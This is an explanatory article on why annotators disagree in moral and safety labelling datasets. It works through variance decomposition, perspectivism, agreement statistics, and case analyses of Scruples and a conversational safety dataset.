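# Whether annotator disagreement in moral and safety datasets comes from the items or from the annotators

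## Labels, disagreement and the competing explanations

Datasets of moral and safety judgments contain texts, images or conversations that people have judged, such as by marking an act as wrong, a comment as toxic or a chatbot's reply as unsafe. AI developers use these judgments to train models, including as a reward signal, and to test finished models. Many of these datasets collect judgments from several annotators for each item, and the annotators often disagree. Why they disagree is an open question. Some researchers attribute the disagreement to the items, which may be vague or pose real dilemmas, while others attribute it to the annotators, who differ in politics, religion and temperament and sometimes answer without much care.

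An item is whatever is being judged, such as an anecdote, a comment or a conversation. An annotator is a person who labels items, though many papers use "rater" or "worker" instead. Disagreement means that different annotators gave different labels to the same item. The spread of labels on one item is its within-item variance, which any explanation of disagreement has to account for.

### From item to gold label

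A dataset builder gathers items, writes instructions, recruits annotators and sends each item to several of them. The annotators often come from a crowdwork platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments. The builder then merges each item's labels, usually by majority vote, into a gold label, which is the answer that counts as correct when someone trains or scores a model. Sometimes an expert chooses the gold label instead.

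*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects labels in two ways. The larger part of the dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote that the author, the other party, everybody or nobody was at fault, or say that they need more information. The verdict with the most votes becomes the label, though the dataset also keeps the tally. For the smaller part, five Mechanical Turk annotators picked the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. Lourie and colleagues had first screened these annotators with a program that rates people's reliability by how far they agree with one another. This screening keeps out careless annotators, but it may also keep out thoughtful people with unusual views and so remove some disagreement before the labelling starts.

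Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets contain a user's prompt and the model's reply but only one safe-or-unsafe label. An annotator may judge the whole exchange when the instructions asked about the reply alone. One annotator could then label a polite refusal to explain bomb-making "unsafe" while another with the same values labels it "safe".

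In one invented moral item, a man tells his brother that he has to work on Saturday and cannot come to the birthday dinner, but he actually stays at home and watches a film. Ten annotators answer whether he did something wrong. Six say yes and four say no, so the gold label is "wrong". In a second item, a man takes forty dollars from his brother's coat during the dinner. All ten annotators say yes, and the gold label is again "wrong". A model trained on gold labels is taught the same answer for both items. It is penalized for saying the lie was not wrong, even though four of the ten annotators gave that answer. Replacing two of the annotators might change the label on the lie.

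*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) sorts datasets by how much they disclose about annotator disagreement. Most commonly, builders release only the gold label, which hides a split such as a six-to-four vote on a white lie. Some release the share of votes, which shows that the white lie is contested but not whether the same four people dissent on other items. Others release each person's labels under an anonymous identifier, and a few add the annotators' gender, race or values, which are needed to test whether social groups differ.

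### Five explanations for one split

Perhaps the white lie is a hard item that splits people even within a single group. The text leaves out whether the brothers get on and whether the man was exhausted, and annotators fill the gaps differently. Someone who knew all this could still be torn between honesty and a person's claim to a quiet evening. Lourie and colleagues take this view of much of their material, concluding that many situations are "naturally divisive". Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, give a clearer example from medical text, where annotators had to name the relation between antibiotics and typhus. They all agreed on a sentence describing antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. Their answers varied widely on another, about the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce. A close reader can infer from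 it that antibiotics treat typhus, but a literal reader finds no clear relation.

The six and the four may instead come from different communities. For example, religious annotators might condemn the lie and secular ones excuse it, in which case the same split should reappear on other items about honesty or family. Annotators might also divide by politics, ethnicity or country. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, takes a firm version of this view for political images. She trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 US adults to predict how audiences with different political and social identities will rate the same image. In her table of causes, she lists overlapping categories, poor material, task design and uneven competence as sources of disagreement that better design can reduce. She treats the remaining disagreement as irreducible and attributes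 it to social identity. The table omits persistent differences between people that group membership doesn't explain.

Two annotators of the same age, party and church can persistently disagree about white lies. One of them may be strict about everything. A tendency to label all items more strictly or more leniently than others do is an annotator main effect. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) distinguish individual identity from group identity. They cite evidence that links agreeableness and conscientiousness to lenient judgments, and they warn against the ecological fallacy of inferring a person's behaviour from the average of their group.

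An annotator can also be strict on some items and lenient on others. For example, the lie to the brother may trouble someone who forgives most lies but holds family occasions sacred. Differences between annotators that appear on some items and vanish or reverse on others are called item-annotator interactions. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) builds its analysis of harmful-language datasets around these interactions. It cites a finding from Sap and colleagues (2022) that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated items in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of item can cancel the two differences, so that conservatives look like everyone else. Sirotkina's position also leans towards interactions, since she finds that the identity that divides viewers changes from image to image.

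It may also be that some of the ten gave unreliable answers. They may have misread the question or rushed to earn more per hour, or they might have said the opposite a week later. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If answers about the white lie are anywhere near that inconsistent, a six-to-four vote is weak evidence of a stable difference between people.

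All five explanations can hold within one dataset, and the split of labels on a single item is consistent with any of them. Telling them apart requires records of who gave which label, across many items that the same people judged. Oesterling and colleagues group the causes more broadly, by remedy. They propose training and quality control for mistaken or careless work, rewriting for an ambiguous policy, and deliberation about whose views to include for a difference of values. They concede that ambiguity and differences of values overlap. For example, a rule against "offensive language" does not specify whether an educational text may quote such language, and settling that question requires a judgment about what counts as harm.

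### The perspectivist argument

Majority voting makes sense if each item has one right answer and any other label is an error. Perspectivism is the opposing view that annotators' differing labels carry information, and that builders should keep and model them instead of reducing them to one.

Aroyo and Welty argued early on against judging a gold standard's quality by how often annotators agree. They observe that competent readers reach different, defensible readings of the same sentence, so low agreement alone does not prove bad work. The medical experts in their experiments agreed on only 30% of sentences. Disagreement also measures how clear a sentence is, because answers vary more on vague sentences than on clear ones. Stricter guidelines remove this information by making annotators choose answers they may not believe in. Aroyo and Welty instead recommend collecting many labels per item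 and keeping the whole distribution, whose shape in their data settled at about 15 annotators per sentence. They attribute disagreement to the sentence, the set of labels on offer and the individual worker, and their account does not include social groups.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, applied the argument across language technology and computer vision. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two answers cannot both be correct. She distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention, and traces it to ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. She includes annotators' social background among these sources. She asks dataset builders to publish the individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

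*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) argues that a majority label can also misrepresent nearly everyone who voted. It cites a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority on more than 89% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each scan has a correct diagnosis and a radiologist's departures from the majority may simply be mistakes. For moral anecdotes, there is no agreed test for separating mistakes from differences in perspective. The paper lists separating subjectivity from error among its open problems. It also acknowledges that a perspectivist approach requires more annotators and methods that standard machine learning does not supply, and that it leaves no single truth to validate a model against.

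The term "perspectivism" covers two claims. The weak claim is that dataset builders should keep individual labels. The strong claim is that disagreement reflects social groups, so a majority vote excludes the views of some of them. The weak claim holds whichever of the five explanations is right, because even identifying a careless annotator requires that annotator's labels. The strong claim is factual and may be false for a given dataset.

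Aroyo and Welty, and in substance Plank, make only the weak claim. Cabitza and colleagues also worry that majority voting ratifies the opinions of the majority group, a concern that belongs with the strong claim. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for evidence. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On labels of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. They also compared groups within a dataset of sentiment labels from 1,481 annotators. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

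The racial gap of 0.05 is small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation is about 0.26. The test for the gap implies about 2,390 observations, more than the dataset has annotators, so its p-value of 0.02 deserves caution. These numbers suggest that the majority vote fails to represent many annotators, and that race, gender and politics explain little about which ones.

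Later writers make the strong claim less cautiously. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination and says it typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Sirotkina makes the claim for evaluative tasks that touch on political or social identity.

The terms "weak perspectivism" and "strong perspectivism" have several meanings. Cabitza and colleagues use "weak" for collecting many labels and then merging them, and "strong" for keeping all the labels through training and testing. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) uses "weak" for preserving the separate labels and "strong" for building disagreement into training, evaluation and explanation. Only Sirotkina's definition of strong perspectivism refers to social groups, since it treats correctness as relative to a group.

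### Doubts among perspectivists, and the builder's choices

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, welcome the perspectivist movement but object that its methods often assume demographics alone can explain disagreement. They cite a hate-speech study by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement well. In their own earlier work, race helped predict hate-speech labels, but gender and education did not. Annotators' social media use and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem helped a great deal.

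Fleisig and colleagues also object that perspectivists seldom state which disagreements they are willing to accept. Annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Labels for toxicity and hate speech have similar limits, which researchers usually leave unstated. Dataset builders should treat disagreement as a fault in the policy or the annotation when they want annotators to apply one policy, and as a finding when they want opinions. If any unusual label might reflect a perspective, builders can no longer use agreement between annotators to filter out spam. Fleisig and colleagues add that most perspectivist papers still score their models against the majority label.

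The explanation for disagreement determines how dataset builders should spend their budget. If the white lie divides people because the text omits the brothers' history, the builder should add the history, since more annotators would only measure the confusion more precisely. Fleisig and colleagues also advise telling annotators what the labels are for and offering an "unsure" option. If communities disagree about the item, the builder has to recruit from those missing from the annotator pool, since US workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young. If people differ mainly within groups, quotas by race or party help much less. The dataset then needs many annotators and a cap on how many items each may label, so that a few prolific people do not set the norm.

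When an item poses a real dilemma, extra labels show how divided annotators are rather than correcting an error. Cabitza and colleagues suggest using at least 12 annotators for a two-way question to get a statistically significant majority. With enough labels, a majority vote tends to cancel out random careless errors, but these errors remain in the full distribution of labels that perspectivists want to keep. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend qualification rounds and checks of whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, which can reduce spam without excluding annotators who merely disagree with the majority.

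## How disagreement can be divided among items, annotators and chance

A builder deciding between more context, a broader annotator pool and stricter quality control needs to know how much disagreement each cause produces. The usual statistical approach treats every label as a sum:

label = overall mean + item effect + annotator effect + item-annotator interaction + error

Suppose annotators rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and the average of all their ratings is 4. One item, a white lie about a birthday dinner, is milder than most, so its item effect is −1. Ana is generally 2 points stricter than the average annotator, so her annotator main effect is 2. She also holds family occasions sacred, which adds 3 points for this item through an item-annotator interaction. Finally, she was tired and misread a line, an error that lowered her rating by 1 point but might raise it next week. Her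 label is 4 − 1 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 7.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of model from psychological testing to annotation. The adapted model separates what an annotator believes the right label to be from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. If one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two occasions and another finds it inoffensive on both, they interpret the remark differently. A third person may think sarcasm is offensive but regularly miss it. That person's labels are consistently lenient but wrong by their own standard, so a stable annotator effect does not always reflect a different perspective.

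The annotator effect, meaning how high or low a person rates on average, need not reflect a moral difference. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of first impressions, treats this effect as ambiguous because someone who gives high ratings throughout may simply favour the top of the scale. It counts only the interaction between annotator and item as evidence of personal taste.

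### What the data must contain

Separating the effects of items and annotators takes a crossed design, in which the same annotators label the same items. If only Ana labels a lie and only Ben labels a theft, the difference between their labels could come from the acts or from the two people. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compares eight safety datasets that record annotators' countries and demographics. In one of them, PRISM, annotators rate only their own conversations with a chatbot, so no two people judge the same item.

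Even crossed datasets usually contain only one label from each annotator for each item. Given Ana's strictness and the mildness of the lie, we would expect her to give a 5, but she gave a 7. Conviction might have added 3 points and carelessness subtracted 1, or carelessness alone might have added 2. *ICCDesign (2026)*, which describes software for reliability studies, therefore combines interaction and error into a single residual term. To separate them for Ana, researchers would need her to label the same item again. They can still detect an interaction that many people share, such as religious annotators being harsher than others on family items, because individual errors tend to cancel when labels are averaged across many annotators and items.

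*Two Emojis of Difference (2026)* estimated how much each source contributes to variation in ratings, though its task is far from safety. Three annotators rated the emojis that several language models had chosen for the same sentences. Because each annotator rated every sentence several times, with different emojis, the interaction between annotator and sentence could be estimated separately from the residual. Of the variance among the random factors, the annotator accounted for 29.1%, the interaction for 22.9%, the residual for 32.6% and the sentence for 7.3%. The annotator figure is based on only three people, and dropping one of them changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases.

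### Severity and disagreement

An item effect moves everyone's label on that item by the same amount, so it cannot make two annotators differ. If ten people all rate a theft 8 and all rate a late arrival 2, the items explain all the variance in the ratings, but there is no disagreement to explain. Within-item variance contains only the other terms:

within-item variance = annotator variance + interaction variance + error variance

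A finding that items account for most of the variance in a dataset's labels shows that some items are worse than others and that annotators broadly recognize which ones. It is not evidence that the items cause the disagreement.

If disagreement comes from the items, some items should have a larger variance in their ratings than others, and those same items should vary widely within every group of annotators, such as people of the same party, religion or country. The simplest version of the model cannot represent this, because it gives the interaction and the error one variance each for the whole dataset. An analyst who suspects that some items are harder than others has to let those variances differ from item to item.

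Testing the prediction also takes many annotators per item, because with only a few, chance alone can make equally divisive items look easy or hard. Suppose every item in a dataset has a 20% chance of being called "unsafe" by any annotator. With five annotators per item, about 33% of the items will get no "unsafe" votes and look unanimous, while about 26% will get two or three and look contested.

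Yes-or-no labels can also make a difference between annotators look like a property of the items. Chew and colleagues apply the sum to a hidden continuous scale, then convert the result into the probability of a particular label. Suppose Ana labels anything above 3 on a severity scale "unsafe" and Carl anything above 7. They agree on mild and extreme items and disagree on those in between, because Ana is stricter by a fixed amount. An item's severity affects whether this difference shows up in their labels, but not how strict either of them is.

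Analysts can avoid the hidden scale by coding "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0 and dividing up the variance of these codes directly. *The magic, memory, and curiosity fMRI dataset of people viewing magic tricks* does this with yes-or-no memory data, and notes that the result is approximate and depends on the probabilities not being close to 0 or 1.

### Two tables with the same vote counts

Four annotators, Ana, Ben, Carl and Dee, each label six items as safe or unsafe. In table A, Ana and Ben call every item unsafe. In table B, each of the six possible pairs of annotators calls one item unsafe.

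| Item | "Unsafe" votes in table A | "Unsafe" votes in table B | Vote count in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | 2–2 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | Ana, Carl | 2–2 |
| 3 | Ana, Ben | Ana, Dee | 2–2 |
| 4 | Ana, Ben | Ben, Carl | 2–2 |
| 5 | Ana, Ben | Ben, Dee | 2–2 |
| 6 | Ana, Ben | Carl, Dee | 2–2 |

Tables A and B have the same vote counts, so a builder who publishes only the counts publishes the same file for both. Every item in both tables has a within-item variance of 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no label, but the disagreement has different sources. In table A, the annotator effect explains all the disagreement because Ana and Ben always say "unsafe" and Carl and Dee never do. Anyone who knows who is answering can predict the answer. In table B, each annotator says "unsafe" three times out of six. No annotator is stricter than another, so the annotator effect is zero and all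 the variance is in the residual, which combines interaction and error.

Table B could therefore come from four people with firm and differing views about each item, or from four people tossing coins. If they labelled the items again, the people with firm views would repeat their answers, and the coin-tossers would match their earlier ones about half the time. Table A is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show why Ana and Ben are strict. They may belong to a community that the other two don't belong to, or they may just be strict individuals, and four people are too few to tell which.

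### A real conversation, split by race

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed safety labels for 1,340 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 60 to 104 annotators. In the opening example, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person gets back. Of 104 annotators, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black annotators more sensitive to the subject.

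The percentages correspond to 9 White and 16 Black annotators who answered "unsafe", or 25 of the 48. If "safe" and "unsure" are combined as "not unsafe", the label has two values and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion answering "unsafe". For all 48 annotators, p is 0.521 and the variance is 0.250. The variance is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230 within the White group and 0.696 × 0.304 = 0.212 within the Black group, and the average weighted by group size is 0.221. The remaining 0.028, about 11% of the total, is the variance between the groups.

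About 89% of the disagreement on this conversation lies within the two groups. Two White annotators picked at random gave different answers 48% of the time, two Black annotators 44%, and one White and one Black annotator 55%. The remaining 11%, which lies between the groups, is more than chance would normally produce, since dividing the same 48 people at random into groups of 25 and 23 would give about 2% on average. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a racial gap, so a typical conversation may show a smaller one.

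The item explanation predicts the large spread within both groups. The spread does not establish that explanation, because careless answers or stable differences between individuals of the same race would produce it too.

### How large a gap has to be

For two groups of equal size there is a simple rule. Let p be the pooled proportion answering "unsafe" and d the gap between the groups, so that their rates are p + d/2 and p − d/2. Each group's rate is d/2 away from the pooled rate, which makes the variance between groups (d/2)², or d²/4. Dividing by the total variance gives the groups' share of the disagreement:

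share = d² / (4p(1 − p))

When the pooled vote is evenly split, 4p(1 − p) equals 1 and the share is d². A gap of 20 percentage points then explains 4% of the disagreement, and a gap of 50 points explains 25%. To explain half, the gap must be about 71 points, with roughly 85% of one group and 15% of the other answering "unsafe". Few pairs of social groups differ that much on any question. In the lynching conversation, 61% of women and 55% of men answered "unsafe", a gap that would explain less than half a percent of the disagreement if the groups were the same size.

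Group differences can also explain only a limited share of the disagreement on lopsided items. If 20% of all annotators call an item unsafe, two equal-sized groups can differ by at most 40 points, which happens when every "unsafe" vote comes from one group. Even then, the difference between groups explains only 25% of the disagreement, because that group is itself split 40 to 60.

The share of disagreement explained by group differences also depends on recruitment. The variance between two groups is w(1 − w)d², where w is the proportion of annotators in one group and d is the difference between the groups' rates. If the two groups kept their rates on the lynching conversation but the pool were 90% White and 10% Black, race would explain about 4% of the disagreement instead of 11%.

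### Why a small share can still matter

Race can change the gold label even though it explains only 11% of the disagreement. Most Black annotators called the lynching conversation unsafe and most White annotators did not, so a majority vote within each group gives opposite labels. In the pool that is nine-tenths White, 39% of annotators would answer "unsafe", so the gold label would be "not unsafe", which most Black annotators reject. Yet race would explain less of the disagreement in that pool than in the actual data. The variance share can't show how badly a majority vote treats a group, because it measures how well group membership predicts an individual's answer.

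However, a reversed majority is not enough to show an important difference without considering the size of the gap and its uncertainty. If 51% of one group and 49% of another say "unsafe", their majorities differ, but the gap explains 0.04% of the disagreement and could disappear with a few new annotators.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for such reversals across cultures. They sorted countries into four quadrants using two dimensions of the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. About 10% of items qualified in most of their datasets, but adding cultural background to their models reduced the variance between annotators by only about 5% on average. One such item is a comment disparaging the Catholic Church. All five annotators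 from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant called it harmful, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

Small samples probably inflate the 10%. Saakyan and colleagues accept quadrants with as few as three votes. When only two quadrants have votes, their rule can flag an item because two of three annotators in one call it "unsafe" and none of eight in the other do. If the true rate of "unsafe" answers were 25% in both quadrants, samples of three and eight people would still flag the item about 16% of the time. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the proportion of sensitive items fell to about 3%. Even 3% would be serious for a company that serves the people in the overruled quadrant.

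### What the agreement measures show and hide

Most papers summarize disagreement in a single number, often Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the items. It is useful for checking whether annotators distinguish the items from one another, but it depends on the range of severity in the dataset as well as on how much annotators disagree.

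Two datasets can have the same amount of disagreement on every item but very different alphas. If ten annotators label each item in a large dataset and every item splits nine to one, two annotators disagree about an item 20% of the time. When half the items have a majority for "unsafe" and half for "safe", shuffled labels would disagree 50% of the time, and alpha is 0.6. When every item has nine "safe" votes and one "unsafe" vote, shuffled labels would disagree only 18% of the time, and alpha is about −0.11. A low alpha for a set of uniformly mild prompts may therefore reflect how the builder chose the prompts.

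Alpha also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. It is −0.28 for both table A and table B. The value is negative because even splits on every item produce less agreement than shuffling the labels would.

Entropy measures how divided the labels on a single item are. It is 0 when everyone agrees, and for a yes-or-no label it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. Unlike alpha, it shows which items are contested, so it is useful for studying hard ones. But it depends only on the vote counts, so every item in tables A and B scores 1 bit.

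The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences between items. It therefore describes severity, and disagreement is only part of the remaining variance. Its simplest form combines differences in annotators' strictness with the residual variance, and gives −0.33 for both toy tables. A two-way analysis, which *ICCDesign* also supports, calculates the variation between annotators separately. This distinguishes the two tables, because annotators account for all the variation in table A and none in table B.

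Another limitation of the intraclass correlation is that, as a description of reliability, it assumes the variance within each unit is the same. *Putting the individual into reliability* examines this assumption in psychological measurement, where the unit is often a person who completes a task many times, and some people are more erratic than average. In an annotated dataset the unit is the item, so the assumption rules out the item explanation's claim that annotators disagree more about some items than others.

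### Groups that change sides

Researchers often test whether a group matters by asking whether its members give more "unsafe" labels overall. This tests for a main effect and can miss differences that change direction across items, like the one Sap and colleagues found among conservative annotators. If one group is 30 points more likely than another to say "unsafe" on half the items and 30 points less likely on the rest, the test finds no overall difference. Yet a 30-point gap explains 9% of the disagreement on every evenly split item.

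Something similar may explain the lynching conversation. In the models that Homan and colleagues fitted to the whole dataset, safety ratings did not clearly vary with race alone. The models added a separate baseline for each annotator to one for each conversation. They let the effect of race vary with annotators' gender, age and education and with the phase of data collection, but not between conversations. A 34-point gap on one conversation is compatible with no average gap across all of them. Similarly, Maurer and colleagues found no reliable main effect of any recorded annotator trait in a dataset of Reddit comments, although hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

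One remedy is to calculate the gap for each item and square it before averaging, so that opposite gaps no longer cancel. Chance differences then add up too, and they can be large in small groups. If Ana and Ben belonged to one party and Carl and Dee to the other, items 1 and 6 of table B would split perfectly along party lines, in opposite directions. The share of disagreement that lies between the parties would average a third. But any other way of pairing the four annotators also gives a third, the share expected by chance with two people on each side. The analyst has to subtract this baseline before attributing any disagreement to party.

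Political scientists have a method that avoids choosing the groups in advance. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalysed a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions and 513 of those people answered them again later. Their model gives each person one position on an ideological scale, and the strength and direction of its effect can differ by question. It then divides the variance within each question, which corresponds to within-item variance in a labelled dataset. On average, ideology accounted for 14% of this variance, stable views that ideology could not predict for 42%, and instability between the two surveys for 45%. With only the first survey, the ideological share stayed nearly the same, but the model could no longer separate stable personal views from instability.

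The 14% share due to ideology depends on how many ideological dimensions the analyst allows. Adding a second raised it to 24% without changing the share due to instability. The method also detects only patterns that run through many questions. If a community held a distinctive view on just one of the 13 questions, most of that difference would count as idiosyncratic, even though its members shared the view.

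## Moral judgments in Scruples and Social Chemistry

Lauderdale and colleagues could separate ideology from personal views because the same people had answered many questions. Large datasets of moral judgments seldom have many answers from each person. Most of Scruples is vote totals from Reddit users, and most rules in Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday social norms, have labels from only one annotator. But each dataset has a small subset in which many people labelled the same items, which is more useful for studying why annotators disagree.

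### How the votes divide in Scruples

The anecdotes in Scruples come from the forum r/AmItheAsshole, where users vote by writing abbreviations in their comments, such as YTA for "you're the asshole". Lourie and colleagues extracted 626,714 of these votes from threads dated November 2018 to April 2019. The median anecdote has eight votes, though some have thousands. In the development set, voters blamed the other party in 54.4% of votes, the anecdote's author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%. They asked for more information in the remaining 2.1%.

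The five verdict categories in Scruples exaggerate the moral disagreement. A voter who blames the author and one who blames everybody agree that the author did wrong. *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online* (De Candia, 2021) counts both verdicts as against the author. Grouped this way, 34.6% of the votes in Scruples are against the author and 63.3% are in the author's favour. Scruples also counts NTA, "not the asshole", as blaming the other party, although the words only clear the author. Two voters who think nobody did wrong can therefore seem to disagree if one writes NTA and the other NAH, "no assholes here". The program that extracts the votes also makes mistakes. When Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 9% of the votes it had recorded against the author meant something else.

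For the smaller Dilemmas set, Lourie and colleagues paired actions from the anecdotes at random. In one pair, all five annotators thought it less ethical to ask a mother and grandmother to quieten a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Because annotators have to pick one action from each pair, how strict they are in general cannot affect the labels. Any disagreement must therefore come from error or from annotators judging particular actions differently (item-annotator interactions).

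### The highest attainable score

When people disagree about an item, no model can predict every vote from the text. Lourie and colleagues estimate the highest attainable score with a method called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). They assume that each label has a true share for each item, meaning the share of votes it would get from an unlimited number of annotators. They fit a Dirichlet distribution to all the vote counts to describe how common each combination of shares is across items. Combining this distribution with an item's own votes gives a range of plausible true shares for that item. They draw from this range thousands of times, score each draw as if it were a model's prediction, and average the scores.

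If all true vote shares from 0% to 100% are equally common for a choice between two actions, the estimated share for an action is (votes for it + 1) / (total votes + 2). A five-to-nothing vote gives an estimate of 86%, and a three-to-two vote gives 57%.

The Dilemmas closely fit the supposition that the share of the annotator pool favouring an action is equally likely to take any value. Lourie and colleagues measure predictions by cross-entropy, which is 0 for a confident, correct prediction and 0.693 for giving two choices equal odds. Under this supposition the best attainable score would be 0.5, and they estimate it at 0.498. About a third of the pairs should then split five to nothing, a third four to one and a third three to two. After a three-to-two vote, there would be a 34% chance that most of the pool favours the action that lost.

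For the anecdotes, which have five possible verdicts, the best attainable cross-entropy is 0.742, and treating all five as equally likely scores 1.609. A perfect predictor would score 0.742 if, on every anecdote, 77% of voters blamed the other party, 15% its author, 4% everybody and 4% nobody. But some anecdotes are much more divisive than others. A Dirichlet distribution that matches both the 0.742 and the overall shares of the five verdicts would put only about one anecdote in ten above 90% consensus.

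BEST is an upper limit only for predictors that see the text but not the voter. For table A in the previous section, BEST would put the limit at chance, even though the annotators' names predict every label. BEST therefore cannot show whether the disagreement comes from the items or from the annotators.

Lourie and colleagues also changed how a model expresses its predictions. An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a function that produces one probability for each label. A probability of 0.5 could mean that annotators split evenly, or that they all agreed but the model cannot determine which label they chose. Their Dirichlet-multinomial layer instead outputs a positive number for each label. The ratio of these numbers gives the predicted share of annotators choosing each label, and their total indicates how certain the prediction is. Outputs of 50 and 50 predict an even split, within about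 5 percentage points. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.1 also give an average share of 50%, but most of the probability is on shares near 0% or 100%. The layer distinguishes disagreement among annotators from uncertainty in the model, but its prediction would be the same whether the annotators formed two opposed camps or were each undecided.

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, performed best in the original experiments. With the new layer, it scored 1.030 on the anecdotes and 0.566 on the Dilemmas. These scores are now of historical interest and do little to explain why the voters disagree.

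### Are the situations "naturally divisive"?

Disagreement seems to have several causes in the examples of divisive items that Lourie and colleagues give. Fifteen voters split eight to seven over someone who kept quiet about a friend's affair, and the researchers describe this as disagreement about a well-understood situation. Five voters split three to two over not tipping for a takeaway, and the researchers think the norm may be unclear in this case. In the Dilemmas, three of five annotators thought it less ethical to expel a man from a hobby group over his concealed gun than to press a date to try new foods. Lourie and colleagues connect this split with American arguments about gun control.

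The gun example invokes political camps, but Scruples doesn't record its annotators' politics. Wan, Kim and Kang (*Everyone's Voice Matters*, 2023) compared five datasets of subjective labels and found no demographic information for the Dilemmas. The Reddit tallies don't describe the voters either, so they cannot rule out stable camps or establish that the situations themselves are divisive.

Lourie and colleagues ran one test that could have revealed camps among annotators. They had 1,000 additional annotators judge the same 20 pairs and fitted a latent trait model, which places each annotator on one or more hidden scales and estimates how each scale affects each answer. If people who put loyalty first tended to answer many pairs alike, one of the scales should reflect it. The model explained the answers little better than one that treats each person's answers as unrelated to each other.

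This result is evidence against strong camps of annotators that persist across many everyday dilemmas. It is weaker evidence against subtler camps, because Lourie and colleagues measured fit against a model that reproduces the frequency of every answer pattern in the sample. Twenty two-way choices allow more than a million patterns. With only 1,000 annotators, some of what that model reproduces is chance, so even a correct set of scales would leave much of the gap unexplained. Lourie and colleagues also suspect that random pairing made the comparisons harder, since neither of two unrelated acts may be clearly worse. Each annotator judged each pair only once, so the unexplained variation could be personal conviction or guesswork.

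### Who votes on Reddit

Reddit usernames let researchers follow a voter from one anecdote to the next. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) uses a dataset that links each verdict on the Scruples posts to the commenter who gave it and the accompanying comment. De Candia used commenters' earlier activity on Reddit to predict their verdicts and reports that this activity influences the verdicts. One possible explanation is that people from different online communities judge the same story differently. But users also choose which threads to answer, so the link could arise because people from different communities comment on different stories.

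Other demographic findings about the forum concern the people being judged. De Candia extracted posters' age and gender from notes such as "24F" and found that voters judged men more harshly. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) examines whether a protagonist's declared gender affects the verdict, and its title states the opposite conclusion. A protagonist's gender is part of the item, so neither finding shows whether male and female voters disagree with each other.

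The voters are not a cross-section of the public. De Candia cites figures showing that 63.2% of Reddit's users are men and that the site is most popular among people aged 25 to 29. The magazine Nautilus, reporting on later research into the forum, mentions a similar skew towards ages 18 to 29. A pool this young may hide disagreements between generations. Voters also choose which anecdotes to judge, which makes the anecdotes hard to compare. If a story about a wedding splits voters and a story about parking does not, the wedding story may be harder to judge, or it may have attracted a more varied group of voters.

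Voters can also influence one another, because the forum displays existing comments below the response form and users can read them before writing their own verdicts. Lourie and colleagues tried to make the votes more independent by counting only direct replies to the post, but this does not stop people from reading the other replies. If voters copy the majority, the tally will overstate how much they privately agree.

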